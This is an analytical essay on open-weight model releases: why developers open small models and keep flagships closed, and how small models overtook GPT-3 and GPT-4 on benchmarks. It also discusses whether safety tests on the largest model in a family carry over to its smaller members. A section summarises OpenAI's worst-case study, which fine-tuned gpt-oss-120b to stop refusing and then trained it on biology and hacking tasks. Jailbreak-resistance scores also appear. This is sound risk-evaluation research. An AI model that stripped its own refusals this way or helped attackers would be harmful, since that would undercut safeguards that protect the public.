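In February 2026 Alibaba opened a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, followed days later by versions with 27, 35 and 122 billion, as Zhang and Xing note in *Alibaba Expands Qwen Open Source Push with Three New Mid-Size Models*. This reversed the order that OpenAI had used for GPT-2. In April Alibaba returned to the usual pattern. It opened the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview proprietary, Claw Times reported.

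In August, Alibaba released the weights of its flagship model. Alibaba (2026) called the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max its most powerful Qwen model to date and promised to release the weights the following week. The announcement gives no reason for releasing them and does not mention safety tests. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that Alibaba published the weights of both this model and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B within a week of the announcement.

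Caution about size does not easily explain this sequence. If Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed because they were too capable to publish, it should have kept this one closed too, unless something else had changed. One change was that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had announced its own giant open model, Kimi K3, a few weeks earlier. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls Alibaba's release an answer to it. A rival's open model could also lower the marginal risk of publishing another, but Alibaba did not make that argument.

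Other developers had already stopped releasing small models before large ones. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarizes a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of 2026. The largest open model that Chinese laboratories released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu concentrated on large models in their new releases, while Alibaba released models of all sizes. According to Hugging Face, a large model no longer distinguishes a laboratory from its competitors, and quantization soon allows large models to run on local machines anyway. Laboratories therefore have less reason to release a small model first.

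In five of those seven months, the largest original open model from the United States had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The exceptions were a 561-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker Nvidia and a 952-billion-parameter model from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Many capable developers have published large open models, whether or not they considered it too dangerous. This doesn't establish that they were right to do so, but it shows that keeping the flagship closed is a choice some companies make rather than an accepted safety standard.

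### The commercial explanation

Commercial incentives may be a simpler explanation for why a company opens its small models and keeps its large ones closed. Publishing a small model it has already trained costs little, because users run it on their own computers. The company also gives up little revenue if rivals already offer something similar for free. In return, outside developers learn its tools and build on its models, and some of them will eventually need something more powerful. Publishing the flagship would put more revenue at risk, because other companies could then host it and charge less.

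Google's own posts fit this account well. Google's open-source blog (2026) introduced Gemma 4 by saying that "open technology is good for our company", as well as for users and the world. The main launch post says that the Gemma models "complement our Gemini models", and recommends Google Cloud to developers who outgrow their own hardware. In 2024 Google had offered first-time Cloud customers $300 in credits and researchers up to $500,000 in total. Gemma has reached developers. Farabet and Warkentin counted over 100 million downloads in March 2025, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported one billion in August 2026.

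This shows that Google had a good business reason to open Gemma, whatever it believed about the risk, but it doesn't prove that Google keeps Gemini closed for commercial reasons.

Some terms of the Llama 3.2 license served Meta's commercial interests by spreading its brand and keeping its largest rivals from using the models freely. Anyone who distributed a product containing the models had to display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who used them to improve another model and then distributed it had to begin that model's name with "Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. The license also banned many harmful uses, in the same words for the 1B model as for the rest of the family.

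A developer can also charge for hosting a model that it gives away. Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a free download and also hosts it, under the name qwen3.6-flash, for customers who would rather not run it themselves. Hosting matters more for very large models. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max takes up 1.2 terabytes, which would fill fifteen data-center processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 gigabytes at the same precision, which fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. Most people who want Qwen3.8-Max will therefore still pay someone to run it, and Alibaba can compete for their business.

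eWeek's *Alibaba Launches 2.4 Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8-Max for Autonomous AI Tasks* places the release within a broader effort by Chinese companies to attract developers with open models. Wallstreetcn likewise concludes that large open models bring in little money directly, and that their developers earn it through hosted access, cloud services, hardware and the software that grows up around a model. Nvidia and its competitor AMD, for instance, tune many of the models they publish to their own chips, so the models advertise the hardware. Competition can also bring a company back to small models. Wallstreetcn attributes Meta's decision to open Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters, in August 2026 to pressure from Chinese developers.

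A weakness of the commercial explanation is that it can account for almost anything, since a closed flagship can be explained as protecting sales and an open one as recruiting customers. The explanation is more convincing when it predicts which companies will open their flagships. Meta, which earned its money from advertising, and Nvidia, which sells chips, could publish large models without giving away their main product. OpenAI and Google sold access to their flagships and kept them closed. Alibaba fits less neatly, because it sold access to its Max models both before and after it opened one.

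A company can have a commercial motive for keeping a model closed and still be sincerely concerned about safety. OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for keeping GPT-3 on its servers. In the first Gemma report, Google wrote that it might use longer testing, staggered releases or other forms of access as capabilities advanced, which implies that some future model could be too risky to publish in the usual way. Google may well think this about Gemini, but its reasons for opening Gemma don't show whether it does.

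A decision with no obvious commercial benefit would be better evidence of a safety motive. The best example among these releases is Meta's decision to delay the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 while publishing a larger version.

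## How small open models overtook GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Publishing a small model while keeping the flagship closed limits what the public can do only as long as small models stay weaker than that flagship. Small models usually trail the flagships of their own year, but they have repeatedly passed those of earlier years. An open model with 7 billion parameters passed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam after about three years. Small open models passed GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in less than a year and a half.

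### Who passed whom, and when

The table lists early matches for each withheld or hosted model. Some may not be the first, because developers did not run every test on every model. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the GPQA science test. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's rating. Ratings shift over time, so they are comparable only within a row. Each delay runs from the older model's first announcement or release.

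| Older model | Small open model | Test | Small model v. older | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B (Feb. 2019) | OpenGPT-2, 1.5B (Aug. 2019) | Predicting text | Similar on most datasets | 6 months |
| GPT-3, 175B (June 2020) | Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | MMLU | 46.1 v. 43.9 | 37 months |
| GPT-3 | Phi-2, 2.7B (Dec. 2023) | MMLU | 56.3 v. 43.9 | 42 months |
| GPT-3 | Llama 3.2 1B, chat version (Sept. 2024) | MMLU | 49.3 v. 43.9 | 51 months |
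| GPT-3.5 (Nov. 2022) | Phi-3-small, 7B (Apr. 2024) | MMLU | 75.7 v. 71.4 | 17 months |
| GPT-3.5 | Gemma 2 2B (July 2024) | Chatbot Arena | 1130 v. 1117 | 20 months |
| GPT-4 (Mar. 2023) | Phi-3-medium, 14B (Apr. 2024) | GPQA Diamond | 33 v. 31 | 13 months |
| GPT-4 | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | Chatbot Arena | 1286 v. 1275 | 15 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (May 2025) | GPQA Diamond | 61 v. 49 | 12 months |
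| o1 (Dec. 2024) | Qwen3.5-9B (Mar. 2026) | GPQA Diamond | 81.7 v. 75 | 15 months |

The Brown students matched GPT-2 by training a model of the same size, and OpenAI published the original three months later. Smaller models matched it only after training methods improved.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark and tested four sizes of GPT-3 on it. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, while guessing would score 25%. Only the 175-billion-parameter version did clearly better. Anyone judging by GPT-3 alone could have concluded that a 13-billion-parameter model had almost no academic knowledge to misuse.

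The same paper included evidence against that conclusion. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9, more than the largest GPT-3. It isn't in the table because its developers had fine-tuned it specifically to answer questions, but its score showed that the right training could make up for a sixteenfold difference in size.

General-purpose models caught up in 2023. Meta reported in *LLaMA* that its 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, and five months later it published Llama 2 7B for anyone who accepted the license. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) reports an MMLU score of 46.1 for Llama 2 7B and scores of 26.6 to 28.1, barely better than guessing, for four open models with about 3 billion parameters. Phi-2, which is slightly smaller than those four, scored 56.3 that December.

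Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) is the best source for comparing small open models with GPT-3.5, because Microsoft ran every model through the same tests. On MMLU, Mistral 7B scored 61.7 and Llama 3 8B scored 66.5, well above GPT-3 but below GPT-3.5's 71.4. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini came close at 68.8. It scored higher than GPT-3.5 on school mathematics (82.5 to 78.1) and lower on medical exam questions (53.8 to 63.4). Microsoft's claim that Phi-3-mini rivals GPT-3.5 is fair, although Phi-3-mini's average across the 20 main tests was a little lower (69.7 to 72.8). The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 models both had higher averages than GPT-3.5.

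Gemma 2 2B then passed GPT-3.5 with human voters. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, announced that it had beaten every GPT-3.5 model on Chatbot Arena. According to VentureBeat, the model has 2.6 billion parameters and led one GPT-3.5 version by 13 points. The usual formula for such ratings converts a lead of d points into an expected share of votes:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

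A 13-point lead means an expected win rate of about 52%, so voters found the two models nearly equal. Google put the uncertainty in Gemma's rating at 10 points either way.

### GPT-4 and after

Whether a small model has matched GPT-4 depends more on the choice of test. The GPQA Diamond scores in the table come mostly from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Phi-3-medium's two-point lead over GPT-4 is about four questions out of 198, which could easily be luck. The 15-billion-parameter Phi-4 clearly outscored GPT-4 on this test in December 2024, with 57.5 against 31.

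Phi-3-medium, which fits on one consumer graphics card, also did about as well in mathematics as GPT-4 had 13 months earlier. It scored 53.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while *ChatGLM* (2024) lists the original GPT-4 at 52.9. But it was still clearly behind on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, where it scored 78.0 and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 86.4.

By 2026 even much smaller models scored at GPT-4's level on knowledge tests. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.5-4B scores 88.8 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4 on MMLU itself, so the comparison is loose. VentureBeat reported that the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 81.7 on GPQA Diamond, against 80.1 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI had released seven months earlier and that has over ten times as many parameters.

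### Did a 1-billion-parameter model really beat GPT-3?

Llama 3.2 1B's win over GPT-3 needs a closer look, because the answer depends on which version of the model one tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues took MMLU's questions from practice exams and similar material in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The main test has 14,079 questions, each with four options. Untrained people recruited online averaged 34.5%. The paper estimates that specialists answering questions in their own fields would average about 90%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the prompt included up to five solved examples and 37.7% without any.

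A raw score includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score will be k plus a quarter of what remains, so:

k = (score − 25) / 75

For GPT-3 this gives 18.9 / 75, or 25%. The next table compares this score with those Meta published for the Llama 3.2 models, also with five examples in the prompt.

| Version | MMLU | Share known, by the formula | Difference from GPT-3 |
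|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 43.9 | 25% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 58.0 | 44% | +14.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 32.2 | 10% | −11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 49.3 | 32% | +5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat, simply quantized | 43.3 | 24% | −0.6 |

The 3B model outscores GPT-3 in its base form. The 1B base model scores far below GPT-3, and no better than the 32.4 scored by a copy of GPT-2 that Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned on exam questions. After Meta fine-tuned the 1B model to follow instructions, it passed GPT-3. The simplest kind of quantization would have erased that lead, but the quantized versions Meta released kept most of it.

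With this many questions, chance shifts a score by less than a point either way, so the gaps of five points or more are real, even though Meta and the original researchers averaged their results slightly differently.

Comparing the base models is a fairer way to judge what each learned from its training text, and GPT-3's base model still scores higher than the 1B model's. GPT-3 was never fine-tuned with 2024's methods, which would probably have raised its score too. Some of the 1B model's 17-point gain from fine-tuning may also reflect learning to answer in the expected form rather than greater knowledge.

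The chat score matters more for a release decision because people download the chat version or fine-tune the base version themselves. A developer that tested only the base model would have ranked it far below GPT-3 and underestimated what it was releasing to the public.

### Why small models improved

Small open models improved mainly because of training, and the network's design contributed little. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes only minimal changes to the architecture since Llama 2.

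One cause was more training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Meta used up to about 7,300 for Llama 3.2 1B, and Alibaba about 21,000 for Qwen3-1.7B. The change began with large models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind reported that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6 on MMLU, 7.6 points more than Gopher, a model four times its size. DeepMind had used a similar amount of computing for both but had trained Chinchilla on far more text. It was looking for the balance of model size and data that produces the best model for a given training budget. Developers of small models deliberately use far more text than that balance calls for. This takes more computing than training a larger model to the same quality, but the smaller model is cheaper to run.

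Better training text also helped. For the Phi models, Microsoft used language models to filter web pages for educational value and to write additional training material. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives the example of a Premier League football result, which might be useful training data for a very large model but takes up capacity that a small one needs for reasoning. Microsoft says Phi-2 matched models 25 times larger trained on ordinary data. This is a developer's account of its own method, but the comparison with the 3-billion-parameter models of 2023 supports it.

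Google's results suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one, improves small models. *Gemma 2* reports that the second-generation Gemma 2B, trained this way, improved significantly on the first, although Google trained it on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion.

The most recent large gains came from reasoning training, in which a model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. In Epoch AI's figures, Phi-4 went from 57.5 to 68.9 on GPQA Diamond when Microsoft released a reasoning version of the same size less than five months later. Qwen2.5 32B challenges the presumption more, because a different company improved it after its release. Alibaba published the model in September 2024, and it scored 47. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version that scored 62 after being trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Alibaba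 could not have measured that ability before publishing, because R1 did not yet exist.

Reasoning training also makes parameter count less informative, since a model that writes for longer uses more computing on each answer. Inkling 2 Mini, an open model whose release Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in November, uses more computing without adding parameters in another way. It is a "looped" model, which runs its data through the same layers several times.

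### The densing law

Several of these improvements come together in one measurement. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N

where N is the model's actual number of parameters and N̂ is its "effective" number, the size that a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, so it performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

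To find N̂, the researchers first trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve for how their error on the test answers falls with size and data:

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

Here D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Models this small score close to chance on hard exams, so the curve cannot predict exam scores directly. The researchers used larger and better-trained models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that predicts score from error. For any new model, they use the second curve to convert its score to an error, then the first to find the size a reference model would need to reach that error if it trained on 1 trillion tokens.

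They applied this to 29 open base models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1 in February 2023, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density at each date followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

With t in days, A is about 0.007, so the doubling time (ln 2 / A) is about 99 days, or 3.3 months. A later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that pace, a model would need about 1 billion parameters to match a score that took 10 billion a year earlier.

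That estimate is probably not reliable enough to plan around. It describes the best model at each date rather than a typical one, and it extrapolates from models with less than a billion parameters to models with hundreds of billions. Part of the team works at ModelBest, a company involved in developing small models, and the reference models share their training data with MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the two densest models in the first study. The MMLU record for GPT-3 also implies a slower pace. Llama 2 7B passed GPT-3 after 37 months with a twenty-fifth of the parameters, so the size required halved about every eight months. But those months include the time before anyone trained a small model on enough text, and Xiao and colleagues found that progress sped up by half after ChatGPT's release.

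They found that Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are less dense than the 8B model Meta made them from. Of the compressed models they checked, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its larger counterpart. Distillation can still produce a better small model than ordinary training would, but the small model doesn't usually have more ability per parameter than the larger one.

### How long until it runs at home?

Epoch AI's measure of the delay is easier to apply to release decisions. It tracked how long it takes for an open model running on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, to match a new frontier model's scores. Using data up to August 2025, it found a delay of 6 to 12 months. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 47 on GPQA Diamond in February 2024, and Qwen2.5 32B equalled that seven months later, in September. In Arena users' votes, Gemma 3 27B passed GPT-4o after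 ten months.

Epoch AI cautions that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The estimated delay is also an average over past releases, so the next one may differ.

More recent figures show that open models as a whole have moved closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, down from its earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months. But many of those models are far too big for a home computer, and size still matters a good deal within a given year. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that ran on a single graphics processor in September 2026 scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index of intelligence, and the best that ran on one server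 scored 10 points below.

### What the scores leave out

A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the questions or very similar ones. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving out fine-tuned chat models, but they note that many developers now mix fine-tuning data into pre-training, which they concede makes some densities inaccurate. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured Qwen3.5-9B at 69% on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, close to the 70.1% in Alibaba's own results. The close match makes misreporting unlikely but doesn't rule out that the model was trained on similar questions.

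Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole trend, since Arena voters write their own prompts and a model can't memorize the answers in advance. But Arena has a different weakness, which is that people may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one. The two kinds of test can disagree sharply:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49 | 1343 |
| Phi-4, 15B (Dec. 2024) | 57.5 | 1258 |
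| Gemma 3 27B (Mar. 2025) | 43 | 1363 |

Phi-4 beats GPT-4o at science questions, but voters would prefer it to GPT-4o only about 38% of the time. Gemma 3 does worse than GPT-4o at science questions, but voters would prefer it more often than not. A developer could truthfully advertise either model as having matched GPT-4o, although each has done so on only one of these measures. In assessing misuse, science scores are better evidence of how much technical help a model could give, and voters' preferences are better evidence of how persuasively it could write, but neither measure tests a dangerous task directly.

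Small models also tend to have less even abilities, in ways that a test of short English questions wouldn't show. On a Hindi translation of MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B's chat model scores 33.5, so its advantage over GPT-3's English score disappears in Hindi. Phi-3.5-mini, an update of Phi-3-mini, scores 94.3 on a test of finding and using information in short documents, but 63.6 when the documents are 32 times as long.

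The most lasting gap is in factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, Phi-3-mini scored 64.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 85.8. Even Phi-3-small, which beat GPT-3.5 on MMLU, scored only 58.1. Microsoft says Phi-3-mini lacks the capacity to store many facts.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can't remove this limit. A skill such as arithmetic is a procedure, which a network may learn to perform with fewer parameters. The year an obscure museum opened can't be worked out from anything else the model knows, so the model must store it. Earlier research estimates that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By that estimate, Phi-3-mini could hold at most a gigabyte or two of facts, even if it used all its parameters to store them.

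Li tested whether knowledge per parameter follows the densing law. The test used 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Under that law, scores at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models with known release dates, they rose by about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

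One step in Li's method may somewhat overstate the effect of model size. Li discarded questions that a weaker benchmark model answered correctly but a stronger one did not, which favors questions that track a model's overall strength. But the gap between 0.13 and 1.3 is large, and Microsoft's TriviaQA results support the same conclusion.

The presumption has held up best on stored knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model released today still can't store a specialist's library, however well its developer trains it. This limit offers less protection in practice, because a user can connect the model to a search engine, as Microsoft recommends for Phi-3-mini. What the model remembers then matters less than whether it can understand and apply what it finds, and small models have gained this kind of ability.

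### One size, six years

GPT-2 and GPT-3 may never have been very harmful, so a model that runs on a phone and outscores either one does not necessarily put anyone in danger. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, and its reasons for hosting GPT-3 instead of releasing its weights were partly commercial.

The trouble for the presumption is that a parameter count does not say which older model a new one resembles. These five models are all of roughly the same size:

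| Date | Model | Parameters | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, small version | 2.7B | 25.9 |
| Sept. 2023 | BTLM-3B-8K | 3B | 28.1 |
| Dec. 2023 | Phi-2 | 2.7B | 56.3 |
| Apr. 2024 | Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 68.8 |
| Mar. 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 88.8 (MMLU-Redux) |

In September 2023, 3-billion-parameter models did little better than guessing, so a developer might have judged them harmless. Three months later, newer models had made that evidence out of date, though they may have been harmless too.

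## Testing the largest model and applying the result to the smaller ones

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, rather than judging it by its parameter count. Thorough tests are slow and expensive, and a model family may have five sizes, so some developers test the largest model and apply the result to the smaller ones. This is a better argument than size alone because it starts from a measurement. How well the result applies to the smaller models depends on how the developer made them and which risk it wants to rule out.

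### What Meta tested for Llama 3.2

The model card for the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models contains the plainest example. Meta had run "uplift" tests on Llama 3.1 70B and 405B to see whether they could meaningfully improve an attacker's ability to plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. For cyberattacks, the card cites two studies of the 405B model, one on whether it made people more skilled or faster at hacking and the other on whether it could carry out ransomware attacks on its own.

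Meta then applied the results of these tests to the 1B and 3B models. Meta says it has "determined" that the weapons tests cover them and "broadly" believes that the cyberattack tests do too, in both cases because the new models are smaller and less capable. The card doesn't include the results of the studies, but Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models had reported no significant uplift in either field.

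Meta tested the general abilities of the 1B and 3B models separately, on more than a dozen benchmarks. For safety, Meta describes adversarial test questions, red-teaming exercises and expert sessions on child safety in the model card, but gives no scores by model size and does not make clear how much of this work involved the two small models. Meta also warns that systems built on smaller models "will have a different alignment profile", meaning a different balance between helpfulness and safety, and recommends running them with a small filter model.

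So Meta claims only that its small models are no better than its large ones at helping with weapons or hacking, not that they behave as well.

### The inference and its conditions

Let C(M) be the most help with a particular harm that an attacker can get from model M, using the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning the attacker can afford. Let T be the level of help that the developer considers too dangerous to publish. The argument then runs:

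C(smaller model) ≤ C(larger model), for any two models in the family

C(largest model) < T

Therefore C(M) < T for every model M in the family.

The logic is valid. If dangerous ability never rises as size falls, a harmless result for the largest model sets a ceiling for all the others. The difficulty is in establishing the premises, and one problem is that no test measures C directly. A test shows what the testers managed to get out of the model, and an attacker with more time or better methods may get more. The argument needs a ceiling on the largest model's ability, but a test supplies a floor. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin:

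S + g + d < T

Here S is the largest model's test score, g is how much further an attacker could raise that score, and d is the largest margin by which any smaller model outperforms the largest one. If the largest model is far below the threshold, the conclusion therefore still holds even when a smaller model occasionally does better. Small errors in g or d can overturn it when the largest model is just below the threshold.

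We have good reason to expect d to be zero or close to it if the developer trained every size on the same data with the same methods and attackers can put equal effort into each. Llama 3.2 only partly meets these conditions, since Meta trained the 1B and 3B models on a new mix of data with larger models as teachers. But Llama 3.1 405B is more than 300 times the size of the 1B model, which scores barely above chance on graduate-level science questions. The 1B model seems very unlikely to be the better assistant for making a pathogen, so Meta's conclusion about capability is probably right.

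### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI put much more effort into estimating g. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models together, with 116.8 and 20.9 billion parameters according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller one runs in as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has.

OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities on the 120B model, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. As released, the model did not reach the level OpenAI calls High in any of these fields. In biology, High means a model gives a novice meaningful help toward creating a known biological threat.

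These results describe the model as OpenAI published it, but an attacker could modify it. To estimate the worst case, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's own training software to fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as they could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They chose the 120B model because it was more capable than the 20B, and did not report the same experiment on the smaller model.

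The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Some of the training material asked it to find errors that had been inserted into laboratory protocols by o3, a closed OpenAI model. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking through some protection to recover hidden text.

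The biology training made the most difference where the released model had refused to answer. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of expert scientists at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Across four in-house biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

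Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking ability. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would be hard to make unnoticed on a live system.

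The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available from open models but would not significantly advance them. They also admitted that a determined attacker could do better with more varied training data or more elaborate tools, so the study reduces g, but not to zero.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six, including training on tasks closer to the biology tests and reporting how often the model refused. OpenAI also corrected one test, ProtocolQA, whose earlier version had overestimated performance.

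METR considers its remaining urgent recommendation, that OpenAI set clear criteria for rating a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgment. It later said it had registered internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore know S fairly well but not T, and cannot work out the margin between them. The margin may have been small in biology. METR points out that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using, all but ProtocolQA.

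METR's endorsement is limited in scope. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and none of its urgent recommendations concerned the 20B model. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says the removal did not alter its conclusions.

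### What OpenAI measured on the 20B model

OpenAI published no biology or hacking scores for the 20B model, but it compared the two sizes on general ability and on safe behavior. The table shows some of the results. The ability scores are for both models at their highest reasoning setting. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | 120B | 20B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1 | 71.5 |
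| HealthBench Hard (difficult medical conversations) | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| AIME 2025 with tools (competition mathematics) | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Safe replies: sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 86.6 |
| Safe replies: violent wrongdoing | 81.7 | 74.4 |
| Safe replies: extremism | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system's instructions | 78.0 | 63.9 |

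The ability scores mostly support OpenAI's decision to test the larger model. The 20B model is much weaker in medicine and clearly weaker in science, so it is unlikely to be the more dangerous model in biology. The two are almost level at fixing software, which is closer to hacking. The 120B model's result probably still sets an upper limit for the 20B model there, but the 20B model is just below it. This small gap did not matter in August 2025, because the 120B model was far from completing a realistic attack.

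The card also shows why the models should be tested at equal reasoning effort. At its highest reasoning setting, the 20B model scored 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, while the 120B model at its lowest setting scored 67.1. On software repair, the small model led by more, 60.7 to 47.9. OpenAI tested the large model at its highest setting. Results from its lowest setting alone would not have set an upper limit for the small model.

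The safety scores can't be carried over in the same way, because a developer that tested refusals only on the 120B model would have overestimated how safely the 20B behaves. In OpenAI's harder set of conversations, the 20B model gave a smaller share of safe replies than the 120B in 8 of 11 categories. On sexual content involving minors, it gave unsafe replies 13.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the 120B. It also did slightly worse against all four groups of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

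### Google's rule of thumb

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google adopts a general policy that a thorough test of one model is often enough to clear weaker ones. The policy rightly compares models by capability rather than size, and the word "often" allows for exceptions.

Google's practice has varied between Gemma generations. For Gemma 2, it tested for several extreme risks and published hacking results for the 27B version, which solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public set, 1 of 13 in Google's own set and none of 13 in a harder one. For Gemma 3, it ran fewer tests but added multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and found that the models' knowledge of these was low.

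Google explains in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on its closed models, that the knowledge such questions test is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score is reassuring but a high one proves little. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a reasonable way to clear a weak model but are less useful for a strong one, which needs the open-ended questions and expert grading that Google also used for Gemini.

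Google DeepMind ran its content-safety tests on every size of Gemma 4 but published no results for weapons or hacking. Microsoft and Alibaba published even less that could be applied from a large model to a smaller one. Microsoft's Phi-3 report gave separate harmful-content scores for the 3.8-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions but included no weapons tests. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3.8-Max contained no safety results that could be applied to the 27-billion-parameter version.

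### Where the ceiling gives way

The Gemma 4 family shows that a smaller model can have an ability that a larger one lacks. Its three smallest models accept audio, and Google trained them on audio data, while the 26B and 31B models take only text and images. Testing the 31B model therefore cannot show what someone might do by giving a smaller one recordings of private conversations. The added danger may be slight, since other software can transcribe speech.

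Size can also be ambiguous. The 26B model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for each token. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 12B model beats it on a hard set of command-line tasks, 18 to 14, and on a simulated customer-service job, 54.4 to 43.0. The 31B model beats both, so testing the family's largest model would still have covered the 12B on these tasks, but testing the 26B would not have.

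Applying a result to smaller models is even less reliable across generations. Gemma 4 12B has less than half the parameters of Gemma 3 27B but scores 78.8 on GPQA Diamond, compared with the older model's 42.4. Google's finding that the Gemma 3 models knew little about weapons is therefore no evidence about the smaller, newer model. The smallest Gemma 4, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, so the earlier finding provides no safety margin even for that model.

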